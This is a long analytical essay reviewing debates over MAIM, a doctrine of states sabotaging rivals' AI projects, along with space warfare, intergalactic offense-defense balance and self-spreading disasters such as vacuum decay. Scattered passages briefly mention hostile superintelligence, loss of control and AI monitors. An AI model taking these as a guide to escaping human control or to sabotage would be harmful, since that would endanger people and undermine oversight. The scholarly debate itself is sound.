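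A state might first sabotage a rival's training run in secret, then openly attack its data centers over the internet, and bomb them only as a last resort. The clearest trigger is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, when AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.

MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests. Under MAD, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, while under MAIM it sabotages a rival's AI project before the project is finished. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that MAIM therefore doesn't require anyone to survive a first strike or to work out who carried out an attack. If sabotage keeps shutting down a company's data center, the company gets no closer to superintelligence, even if nobody can identify the saboteur.

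MAIM requires AI projects to be easy to watch, easy to disrupt and hard to protect, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they are. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company that tried to fix these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors.

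### Are AI projects easy to disrupt?

States have shown that they are willing to sabotage weapons programs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These precedents are mixed evidence that sabotage works, since North Korea already had nuclear weapons and kept expanding its arsenal despite the cyberattacks. None of the targets was a nuclear power as strong as its attacker.

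Even Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AI hardware would be harder to hit because it is spread over many sites with different equipment, and operators who noticed an attack could turn off the power. If an attack corrupts a training run, developers can go back to the last good copy of the model. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other. This slowed both teams but never stopped either one.

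Mazarr, in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a state could hide data centers, rebuild them, or train one model across many locations. Delaney's later review also gives reasons sabotage might work. Computing power is still very concentrated, and moving it would take time, which might let the state that is behind catch up. A saboteur could also claim to have hidden malicious code in a model, which might make the model's owners afraid to use it for military purposes.

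Sabotage can be useful even if it only delays a project. If China is six months behind, delaying the American project by six months closes the gap. But the delay has to be one-sided. If each side's sabotage slows the other's progress by a quarter, the follower needs eight months instead of six to reach the leader's current position, and neither side gains on the other.

The threat of delay may also be too weak to deter anyone. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had argued earlier that a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. If that is right, even a 10 percent chance of getting past the saboteurs is reason enough to try, unless failure brings some further punishment. MIRI expects that an effective threat would have to include attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which are much more likely to start a war.

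Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still steer a determined rival toward less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. If the rival carries on regardless, everyone will know what it intends. This defense is reasonable but more modest than the original claim, because a threat can usefully slow a rival down and reveal its intentions without deterring it.

### When should a state attack?

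A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but progress toward superintelligence comes in small steps, and a state can keep taking steps that are each too small to justify a war. MIRI argues that waiting for a full intelligence recursion before reacting would be dangerously late. An earlier trigger would be hard to define, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do.

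Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without an exact trigger. American generals have said they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested that threat by taking down the American power grid. Small acts of sabotage can also show a rival which actions will draw a response. But the power grid is an easier case, since everyone would notice a nationwide blackout. As AI research sped up in 2026, no single day stood out as the one when a rival should have acted.

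A state also has to see what its rival is doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that counting chips and data centers is enough. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much of its success to better algorithms. There are also at least a dozen American companies and several European ones to watch. A spy who can check on a rival's progress can usually steal its secrets too.

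A state might miss a rival's breakthrough, or it might bomb a Chinese data center whose chips were bought for an ordinary cloud service. High stakes make the second mistake more likely. Suppose a government considers being dominated five times as bad as the war that sabotage might start, and an attack would prevent domination. It should then attack whenever it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 20 percent. A government that attacks at 25 percent will be wrong three times out of four. Arnold fears that each side would anticipate the other's reasoning and try to strike first.

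The time available to check depends on how fast AI improves. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months or years under most projections, and that inspections could support an earlier and safer trigger. MIRI thinks this is circular, because states are supposed to secure inspections by threatening sabotage, but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would rather limit activities where cheating is easier to detect, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place, though these limits would also hold back a lot of useful AI.

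### The risk of escalation

A country whose AI projects are sabotaged may retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a serious cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data center would be far more provocative than a cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could encourage that preference by threatening massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects.

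Hendrycks and Khoja think critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from racing to superintelligence. They argue that states will be tempted to attack anyway, so it is better to agree on warnings and limits beforehand. This is a good reply if governments already see the race as a matter of survival, but if they don't, a public doctrine of sabotage could help persuade them that it is.

Mazarr saw little sign of such fear in either government. American officials assumed they would stay ahead, and most reports on Chinese thinking described a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. That may be changing. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky 2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. His warning concerns particular dangers, though, and falls far short of a threat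 to bomb data centers.

Delaney's review puts rough numbers on the whole argument, taking the United States as the leader:

- There is a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China will carry out enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months.
- If it does, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

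Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. These are one person's judgments. If each were ten percentage points lower, the result would be 15 percent, and if each were ten points higher, it would be 39 percent. Delaney treats whether MAIM would be good as a separate question. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, but someone who thinks nuclear war is the greater danger would not.

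### If AI projects can be protected

Suppose developers learn to train models on scattered computers, bury the most important sites and keep spies out. *Against racing to AGI* warns that MAIM would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The period before the protection is finished could be even worse. A state that can disrupt its rival's project this year but not next has a reason to act now. If it has already missed its chance, it can only race, negotiate or go to war. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might choose war.

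Supporters of MAIM therefore want AI projects to stay vulnerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares leaving them vulnerable to the treaty that limited missile defenses. Delaney lists some policies that would follow. Governments would build data centers far from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people, and would deliberately stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. But thieves and terrorists could exploit the same weaknesses.

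Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would disperse, conceal and harden its own. In this view, "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD," because peace then depended on weapons that a first strike couldn't destroy. Another RAND proposal, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), also calls for AI projects that can withstand an attack, along with ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons.

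Both camps appeal to the Cold War, but they compare AI projects to different parts of it. Protecting an AI project makes everyone safer if the project is like a missile submarine, because a rival gains nothing by striking first. But if it is like a missile defense that will soon make retaliation impossible, protecting it gives the rival a reason to strike before the defense is ready. Which comparison is right depends on how large a lead superintelligence would bring. Mazarr expects it to arrive through many small steps and to advance unevenly, so no country gets a sudden, overall advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect recursive AI improvement to turn a small lead into an enormous one. The faster progress of late 2026 is some evidence that Hendrycks and Khoja are right about speed, but it doesn't show that discoveries will become working weapons as quickly.

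Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests a different deterrent. States would publicly agree that anyone who breaks an AI treaty should lose more than they gained by it, so they would not need to catch every project in time. But a country that had gained a decisive advantage could ignore the others, so the proposal is also addressed to the future superintelligence, which would know what remedy people had wanted but might not care, depending on its goals.

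### Vulnerable data centers and safe missiles

MAIM needs offense to win against data centers and lose against nuclear forces. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because a nuclear deterrent can work with very few survivors. Suppose a country has 20 data centers and needs at least five to continue its AI project. It also has 20 nuclear missiles, and its enemy fears losing even one city. The table shows what happens if an attack destroys each target independently with the same probability:

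| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of stopping the AI project | Chance that at least one missile survives |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 96% | 88% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | 18% |

If attacks succeed 90 percent of the time, sabotage would probably work and so would nuclear deterrence. At 60 percent, the AI project usually survives, and at 99 percent, the nuclear deterrent is usually destroyed. The two kinds of target also differ in ways that help Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A huge data center is harder to hide than a submarine, and one that survives an attack needs months to finish its work, so the attacker can try again.

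MAIM's assumptions about nuclear forces now and later are harder to reconcile. Today the forces must be able to survive a disarming strike, or a quarrel over sabotage could lead to one. But one of the main reasons to sabotage a rival's project is the fear that a superintelligence could defeat those forces. A government that was sure its submarines would stay hidden even from a superintelligence would have much less to fear from losing the race. It might still worry that its rival would lose control of the AI, but it would have less reason to risk nuclear war by sabotaging a data center.

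## Expansion into space

A missile submarine can survive a first strike because the attacker doesn't know where it is. Most satellites lack that protection, since anyone who tracks one can calculate where it will be next week. Predictability matters just as much in arguments about war between stars and galaxies. Some writers conclude that a civilization spread across a galaxy would be almost impossible to conquer. Others think spreading out would eventually destroy us, because a single settlement could start a disaster that reaches all the others.

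### Satellites and orbits

*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that attackers have the advantage in orbit. On land, defenders benefit from nearby supplies, places to hide and fortified positions, and an attack usually loses strength as it advances. Defenders in space lose most of these benefits, so Kleitz considers an immediate counterattack the best defense there. Kleitz accepts that this gives states a reason to strike first, but thinks deterrence and arms control could still prevent a war.

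The Space Review's *The future of war in space is defensive* argues the opposite. It quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who wrote that offense may appear stronger in space because there are no terrain obstacles and few valuable targets. It responds that this describes satellites nobody has prepared for war. Defenders could harden them, make them maneuverable, add decoys, and divide their work among many spacecraft. But it concedes that the satellites then in orbit lacked adequate defenses. Much of its disagreement with Gray is therefore about what defenders could build.

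Suppose an attacker has 50 interceptors, each able to destroy one satellite. The attacker can fire five at each satellite in a network of 10 large ones, but can destroy at most 1 percent of a network of 5,000 small ones. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* concludes that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance decisively toward defense.

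Even a large constellation is vulnerable to a nuclear explosion in low orbit, which could disable many satellites at once. For this reason, a report described by Small Wars Journal (2026) recommends spreading satellites over low, medium and high orbits. Jamming can also make satellites useless without destroying them. According to a speaker in CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*, nearly every country with military space capabilities has some form of electronic warfare, while far fewer have more escalatory weapons.

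Anders Sandberg, who studies the physical limits of advanced civilizations, told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that Earth orbit is dangerous because everything there is close together and moving fast. He said someone on Mars would be much safer because a missile from Earth would take months to arrive, and the target could move in the meantime.

### An early lead in the solar system

A country that got most of the solar system's resources first might not need to win a war in orbit. *How to make the future better* argues that taking resources nobody owns could make a temporary lead in technology permanent, without any fighting. It mentions a billionfold increase in energy over the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is about right, since Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Solar collectors that caught a millionth of the Sun's output would gather about 2,000 times as much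 energy as Earth receives from the Sun.

On Earth, a follower can often catch up once the leader's growth levels off, but in space the leader may have taken the best materials by then. Suppose two companies send machines to mine asteroids and build more machines, and each company's fleet doubles every year. If one company starts four years earlier, it will have 16 times as many machines as its rival when the asteroids run out and will have used about 94 percent of the material, compared with 67 percent if it starts one year earlier.

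If one country expands into space first, whether it keeps its share of the resources depends on whether a later arrival can take some by force. The law offers limited guidance. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space, but since 2015 American law has let companies own the resources they extract there. *How to make the future better* suggests delaying large-scale extraction and settlement to keep more options open. But a country that could fill the solar system with self-replicating machines might already dominate Earth, in which case the decisive contest would have happened before the expansion into space.

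### War between two galaxies

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) imagines a civilization in the Andromeda galaxy attacking a roughly equal one in the Milky Way, 2.5 million light-years away. Each can use the energy of its whole galaxy and has invented every technology that known physics allows, which excludes wormholes and faster-than-light travel. Millidge considers three kinds of weapon: lasers, fast projectiles and invasion fleets.

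The lasers would draw power from Dyson spheres, which are shells or swarms of solar collectors around stars. Millidge estimates that if Andromeda's lasers all hit the same spot, they could deliver 10³⁵ watts. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam would need about a millisecond. (Millidge gives 10 microseconds, but the mistake doesn't affect his conclusion.) The target would get no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the beam.

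Aiming is the main difficulty. The attackers see their target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so their information is 5 million years old when the beam hits. Millidge thinks they could still predict the positions of stars and planets, but they could not predict where a habitat would be if it kept changing course at random.

Focusing the beam is also harder than Millidge suggests. He says lasers thousands of kilometers wide could hit a region a few hundred kilometers across. But he also calculates that a telescope would have to be about 100 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun to see a detail one kilometer wide in Andromeda. The same optical limit applies to a laser. To hit a spot 300 kilometers wide at that distance, the attackers would need an array about 50 million kilometers across. The beam from a laser 5,000 kilometers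 wide would spread to about 3 million kilometers across.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of the essay, raises the same objection. Its estimate of the necessary size seems far too high for a target that large. A civilization that could build Millidge's telescope could presumably build the array too, so the correction makes the weapon harder to build but doesn't rule it out.

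### Projectiles that can steer

An attacker could hit a moving habitat with a self-steering projectile that travels at close to the speed of light. The projectile could survey the Milky Way in the last tens of thousands of years of its flight, choose a target and keep correcting its course. Its speed alone would destroy almost anything it hit, so it wouldn't need explosives.

But a projectile is slower than light, so the defenders may see it coming. If the distance is D light-years and the projectile travels at a fraction b of the speed of light, the longest possible warning in years is:

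D × (1/b − 1)

A projectile launched from Andromeda at 90% of the speed of light would arrive about 278,000 years after the light from its launch. At 99%, the warning falls to about 25,000 years, but the launch takes nearly five times as much energy. Defenders get the full warning only if they notice the launch, and Millidge expects attackers to hide it among their ordinary industrial activity. He thinks a projectile would be easier to spot in the empty space between galaxies, or when it started hitting dust near the Milky Way.

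Defenders can deflect a projectile without destroying it. They can use a laser to blind its sensors and burn material off one side, which pushes it off course. Space is so empty that a projectile that misses its target will probably hit nothing.

A habitat can have very little time to deflect the projectile. If its own telescopes first see the projectile one light-hour away, the light takes an hour to reach them, and the projectile arrives less than seven minutes later. A laser fired from the habitat would reach it with only about three and a half minutes left. To make it miss by 100 kilometers, the laser would have to push it sideways at nearly 500 meters per second.

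According to the anonymous critique, deflection would take far more energy than Millidge implies. Its estimate is 10²⁰ joules for a smaller push, of 25 meters per second, on a billion-kilogram projectile. Scaling this up to 500 meters per second gives about 2 × 10²¹ joules. But the same projectile at 0.9 of light speed carries about 10²⁶ joules, so the attacker has still used tens of thousands of times as much energy as the defender.

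The attacker can respond by sending decoys and huge numbers of small projectiles timed to arrive together. If one laser station can deflect 1,000 projectiles a second and a million arrive within 100 seconds, the defenders need ten stations within range. The stations can keep firing as long as they have power, unlike a warship with a limited supply of interceptors. Millidge thinks this gives the defenders the advantage if they have enough stations and the first strike doesn't destroy too many of them.

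### Invasion fleets

An invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives. If it uses rockets, it has to carry the braking fuel the whole way. If the exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, a ship slowing from half the speed of light has to begin braking with a total mass of about 240 tonnes for each tonne that arrives. At 0.9 of the speed of light, it needs about 2.5 million tonnes for each tonne that arrives.

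Attacking ships that brake with rockets point their exhaust toward the defenders, who might watch it for thousands of years. A magnetic sail could slow the ships without fuel by dragging against the thin gas in space, but Millidge expects the drag to give off radiation that reveals them. The surviving attackers would then face an opponent with all its industry nearby, while their own supplies were millions of years away.

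Millidge therefore expects fleets to matter only late in a war. Attackers might then slip small self-replicating machines past a damaged sensor network. If these machines found somewhere to multiply, they could build weapons inside the defender's galaxy and aim them with much newer information.

### Why moving habitats are hard to hit

Millidge argues that the best defense is to avoid depending on anything that stays in a predictable place. A cautious civilization would take hydrogen out of its stars and distribute it among billions of habitats as fuel for fusion reactors. Each habitat would change its orbit at random from time to time, so attacks on the civilization would accomplish little.

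Over 5 million years, even a modest change of speed makes a habitat much harder to attack. If it changes its speed by 100 meters per second in a direction the attacker can't predict, it could end up anywhere within about 1.7 light-years of where the attacker expected, ignoring gravity. The attacker could widen the 10³⁵-watt beam to cover that whole area, but each square meter would then receive less than a tenth as much energy as sunlight delivers at Earth.

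The critique points out that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones, so they aren't invisible. But an attacker who sees where a habitat was millions of years ago still doesn't know where it is now, so this visibility matters less than it seems. The heat would be more useful for guiding a steerable projectile as it nears its target.

Scattering has drawbacks. A Dyson sphere uses a star's energy more efficiently, and a large artificial mind can think faster if its parts are close together. But a civilization can't stay concentrated in peacetime and scatter when war begins, because a laser attack gives no warning. Millidge also recommends hidden backup factories, duplicate sensors, and weapons that can strike back after a surprise attack.

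He concludes that in a war between two prepared civilizations, the attacker would lose more than it could gain. Attacks would mostly come from civilizations that hated their neighbors enough to ignore the losses, or that found an unprepared target.

### Neighboring stars

The advantage from distance shrinks quickly on smaller scales:

| Distance between the two sides | Age of the attacker's information when a laser hits | Longest warning of a projectile at 0.9 of light speed |
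|---|---|---|
| 5 light-years | 10 years | 7 months |
| 1,000 light-years | 2,000 years | 111 years |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 278,000 years |

If the attackers are only 5 light-years away, the same change of 100 meters per second moves a habitat about 32 million kilometers from where they expected it. A laser as powerful as the Sun could cover the whole area where the habitat might be with light about 90 times as strong as sunlight at Earth, which would probably destroy an ordinary habitat. The habitat would have to change its speed by about 1,000 meters per second to reduce the beam to roughly the strength of sunlight at Earth.

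Millidge accepts that offense and defense are much more evenly matched between neighboring stars, though he still thinks defense has a small advantage. Sandberg found in a similar calculation that a Dyson sphere's lasers could vaporize planets many light-years away but could not reliably hit spacecraft that moved at random. He thinks war is unlikely on some scales but not on others. It might get harder as people first spread through the solar system, easier once they can travel well between stars, and harder again between galaxies.

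### Can known physics tell us about mature technology?

The critique calls Millidge's reasoning circular because he assumes that the two sides are equal. This charge seems unfair, since comparing equal sides is a reasonable way to separate the offense-defense balance from differences in strength. But the assumption limits his conclusion, because a civilization a billion years older might overwhelm a well-prepared neighbor by having far more resources.

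A more serious worry is that people in 2025 may know too little about what is possible. Someone in 1900 who calculated how many artillery shells it takes to level a city would not have accounted for nuclear weapons. Zweibelson's *Reconceptualizing the Space Domain* warns against carrying beliefs about war on Earth into space, and the lasers, missiles and invasion fleets that Millidge describes resemble the weapons of an ordinary war.

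Sandberg suspects that the most dangerous weapons of the future may be computer viruses and very persuasive ideas. The more an attacker knows about a target, he says, the less energy it takes to do harm. Millidge mostly sets such weapons aside. He expects cyber defense to win in the long run and assumes a civilization united enough to resist propaganda.

The claim that aiming is delayed is better supported than the claim that defenders spend less. The delay depends only on the speed of light, which strong evidence supports, while the claim about spending depends on the cost of sensors, lasers and habitats that nobody has built. New physics could help either side, but a new defense may stop only one kind of attack, and a single attack with no defense could be enough to destroy everyone.

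### Disasters that spread by themselves

Jordan Stone (2025), a doctoral student who works on space policy, worries mainly about attacks or accidents of that kind. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone argues that spreading across a galaxy protects people from local disasters such as asteroids and nuclear wars, but not from disasters that spread by themselves.

One possible threat is vacuum decay. Physicists think empty space may not be in its most stable state. If a region of it fell into a more stable one, the change would spread outward at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The post *Vacuum Decay* says that no known natural process, even the largest supernova, comes close to setting this off, but that a very advanced civilization conceivably could. Other possibilities include self-replicating machines that hunt down civilizations,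 and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.

Stone lists ten such risks and guesses how likely each is to be possible, and to end a galactic civilization if it happened. These are the five that he considers most likely to be possible:

| Risk | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilization |
|---|---|---|
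| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Hostile artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |

He gives each of the other five, such as time travel and collisions with other universes, a 10 percent chance of being possible. If all ten were independent, his numbers would imply a 99.6 percent chance that at least one is both possible and deadly.

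Lukas Finnveden, who also took part in the debate over AI 2027, disagreed in a comment on the post. He doubts that self-replicating machines would destroy an advanced civilization, because it could watch for them and destroy their weapons before there were too many. He also thinks Stone's figures for superintelligence and aliens depend on offense having the advantage, which he considers less than 50 percent likely, partly because defenders can keep moving unpredictably. Without those three risks, Stone's numbers imply about a 74 percent chance, much of it from vacuum decay.

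Finnveden pointed out that Stone's 50 percent estimate for vacuum decay was the probability that it is possible, not that anyone could cause it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could cause anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden gave a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms as a counterexample. Physicists can describe one, but nobody could build it because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter.

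Physicists disagree about whether our vacuum could decay into a more stable one. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed 20 physicists, who on average gave a 46 percent chance that a more stable vacuum exists. Their answers fell into three groups of about equal size: 0 to 10 percent, 50 percent, and 70 to 95 percent. *Destroying the universe*, an essay on the physics, puts the chance at about 90 percent, but gives only a 25 percent chance that anyone could trigger vacuum decay, even with the resources of a galaxy. It still advises against letting everyone colonize space without restrictions.

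By February 2026 Stone had changed his mind about ordinary war. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, he expects defense to have the advantage between civilizations in space, and puts the chance that his galactic risks are real at 20 to 70 percent "depending on the day." This is consistent with still fearing vacuum decay, because Millidge's conclusion is mainly about whether an attacker can gain by taking another civilization's resources. Vacuum decay destroys those resources, so it would appeal only to someone who wanted destruction or was willing to threaten it.

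### Is disaster nearly certain?

Stone argues that even a tiny risk becomes nearly certain across enough settlements and enough time. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that a civilization with 100 billion settled star systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this kind of risk every century.

Suppose each system has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of starting a disaster that nobody can stop. With 100 billion systems, the risk to everyone is about 10 percent in the first century, 63 percent over a thousand years, and more than 99.9 percent over 10,000 years.

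This assumes that the risk stays constant. If the risk from each system instead halved every century, the total would never exceed about 18 percent, however long the civilization lasted. If the risk fell more slowly, to half its original level in the second century, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, the total would reach about 53 percent after 100,000 years and 76 percent after 100 million, and would keep approaching 100 percent.

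While the number of settlements is growing, the risk per settlement has to fall even faster to avoid near-certain disaster, because its decline must offset both the growth and the passage of time. If a civilization expands at a constant speed in all directions, the number of settled systems grows about eightfold each time its age doubles, until it runs out of room.

It also requires the disaster to be physically possible. If there is a 25 percent chance that anyone can trigger vacuum decay, the total chance of destruction by this route can't exceed 25 percent, even with infinitely many settlements.

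The risk might fall if civilizations learned to detect dangerous projects, or if fewer people wanted to start them. Stone thinks the most likely motive would be to end suffering on an enormous scale, so preventing such suffering would make everyone safer. But we have no record of how such risks change over thousands of years. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, discusses a related argument by the philosopher David Thorstad. If the risk of extinction stays high, humanity probably won't have a long future, so the case for protecting that future depends on the risk falling after a dangerous period. People hope that settling space could help humanity get through that period, but Stone's argument suggests it could start another dangerous period.

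Stone also points to earlier critics of expansion. In his 2020 book *Dark Skies*, Daniel Deudney argues that expanding into space increases existential risk, and Phil Torres argues in a 2018 article that colonizing the galaxy would make civilization less secure. Sandberg describes one version of this view, in which scattered settlements can easily destroy one another and so end up in a security dilemma. He rejects it because an attacker has to know where to aim. This is a good reply for distant mobile habitats, but it doesn't apply to people on planets or to disasters that need no aiming.

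### If defense has the advantage

If Millidge is right, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. He expects wars mainly where two groups reach the same galaxy at about the same time, before either has built its defenses. Once those defenses are built, even an AI that wanted to turn everything into paperclips would get more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading another.

How people first divide up space would then matter enormously. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) considers three methods. If people can keep whatever they reach first, the groups with the most power at the time of launch could keep that power indefinitely. An auction would favor the richest bidders. A formal plan might be fairer, but a mistake in it could also last indefinitely. Later trade or gifts could change who owned what, but the outcome would still depend heavily on the first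 division.

That division could come surprisingly early. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it. Each spacecraft could carry an AI and tiny robots to build industry on arrival. If AI greatly speeds up research and manufacturing, such launches might become possible within decades.

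If defense is strong in space, a group may be impossible to dislodge after it arrives. This gives people a reason to agree on rules before anyone launches, but also to launch before the rules are ready. Delaying launches works only if others can detect and stop a group that cheats, which strong defense makes harder.

A peaceful universe could still be terrible, because if defense protects good societies, it would also protect a government that tortures its people. Outsiders might only be able to negotiate. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, adds that whether we should want our descendants to settle the galaxy depends on whether they would use it better than whoever would otherwise settle it.

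### If offense has the advantage

If a single settlement could destroy all the others, governance would have to be in place before expansion began. Orders sent later would arrive too late, because a message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so settlers would have to carry both the rules and the means of enforcing them.

Stone wants to ban interstellar travel until someone has solved this problem. By his standards, a government would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, know every way to cause a galactic disaster, and detect and stop any attempt. It would also have to be impossible to overthrow or evade, and able to deal with any aliens it met. He admits this comes close to describing God and sounds authoritarian. Such a government would be much like the surveillance regime Bostrom considers for a vulnerable world, but it would cover a far larger area, with no prospect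 of outside help if it went wrong.

In the 2026 post, Stone looks for less drastic solutions. He argues that disaster becomes likely when civilizations are powerful, numerous and free to develop different values, so changing any one of these would reduce the danger:

- An enforcer could stop any civilization from gathering enough energy to trigger vacuum decay. But the enforcer would need enormous power, and might become corrupt or cause the disaster itself.
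- Settlers could send the same AI system to every star, so that all the settlements behaved alike. But they would then share any flaw in that system.
- People could live in virtual worlds and send only machines to collect resources, or they could stay in the solar system and give up most of what the universe offers.

The danger would also be smaller if advanced civilizations tended to reach similar moral views, or at least agreed not to risk destroying everyone. Finnveden is fairly hopeful that people would find a solution if expansion were clearly going to end in disaster. He expects very capable AIs to arrive well before interstellar colonies, which would leave time to design something like AI monitors that travel with the settlers. He says this depends on people solving the alignment problem first.

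However, no human government could stop aliens from triggering vacuum decay. Its effects could already be on their way, and we would see nothing before they arrived. Sandberg calls even vacuum decay "only a local problem," because distant galaxies are moving apart too fast for the destruction to reach them all. It could still destroy every place that humans had settled.

### A civilization on one planet

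Humanity is vulnerable whichever side is right, because Millidge's argument for strong defense applies only to a civilization that has already scattered and prepared. Earth's orbit is predictable, so a galactic civilization could aim at it from millions of light-years away. Even settlements on several planets and a Dyson sphere around the Sun would be easy targets.

Earth's survival is some evidence that no hostile galactic civilization is nearby. Millidge points out that Earth has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so such a civilization would have had plenty of time to notice. Wiblin infers that an attack in the next thousand years is very unlikely. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to discuss it if Earth had been destroyed. Our radio signals and city lights are also recent, so a civilization that attacks only rivals with technology may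 not have noticed us yet.

Danger from other humans could come much sooner. Light takes only minutes or hours to travel between planets in the solar system, so a rival could track its targets with little delay. Millidge recommends putting part of civilization in freely moving habitats far from any planet. These could serve as a backup if Earth were attacked, but they would not survive vacuum decay. If they became independent, they would also increase the number of groups that might one day cause it.
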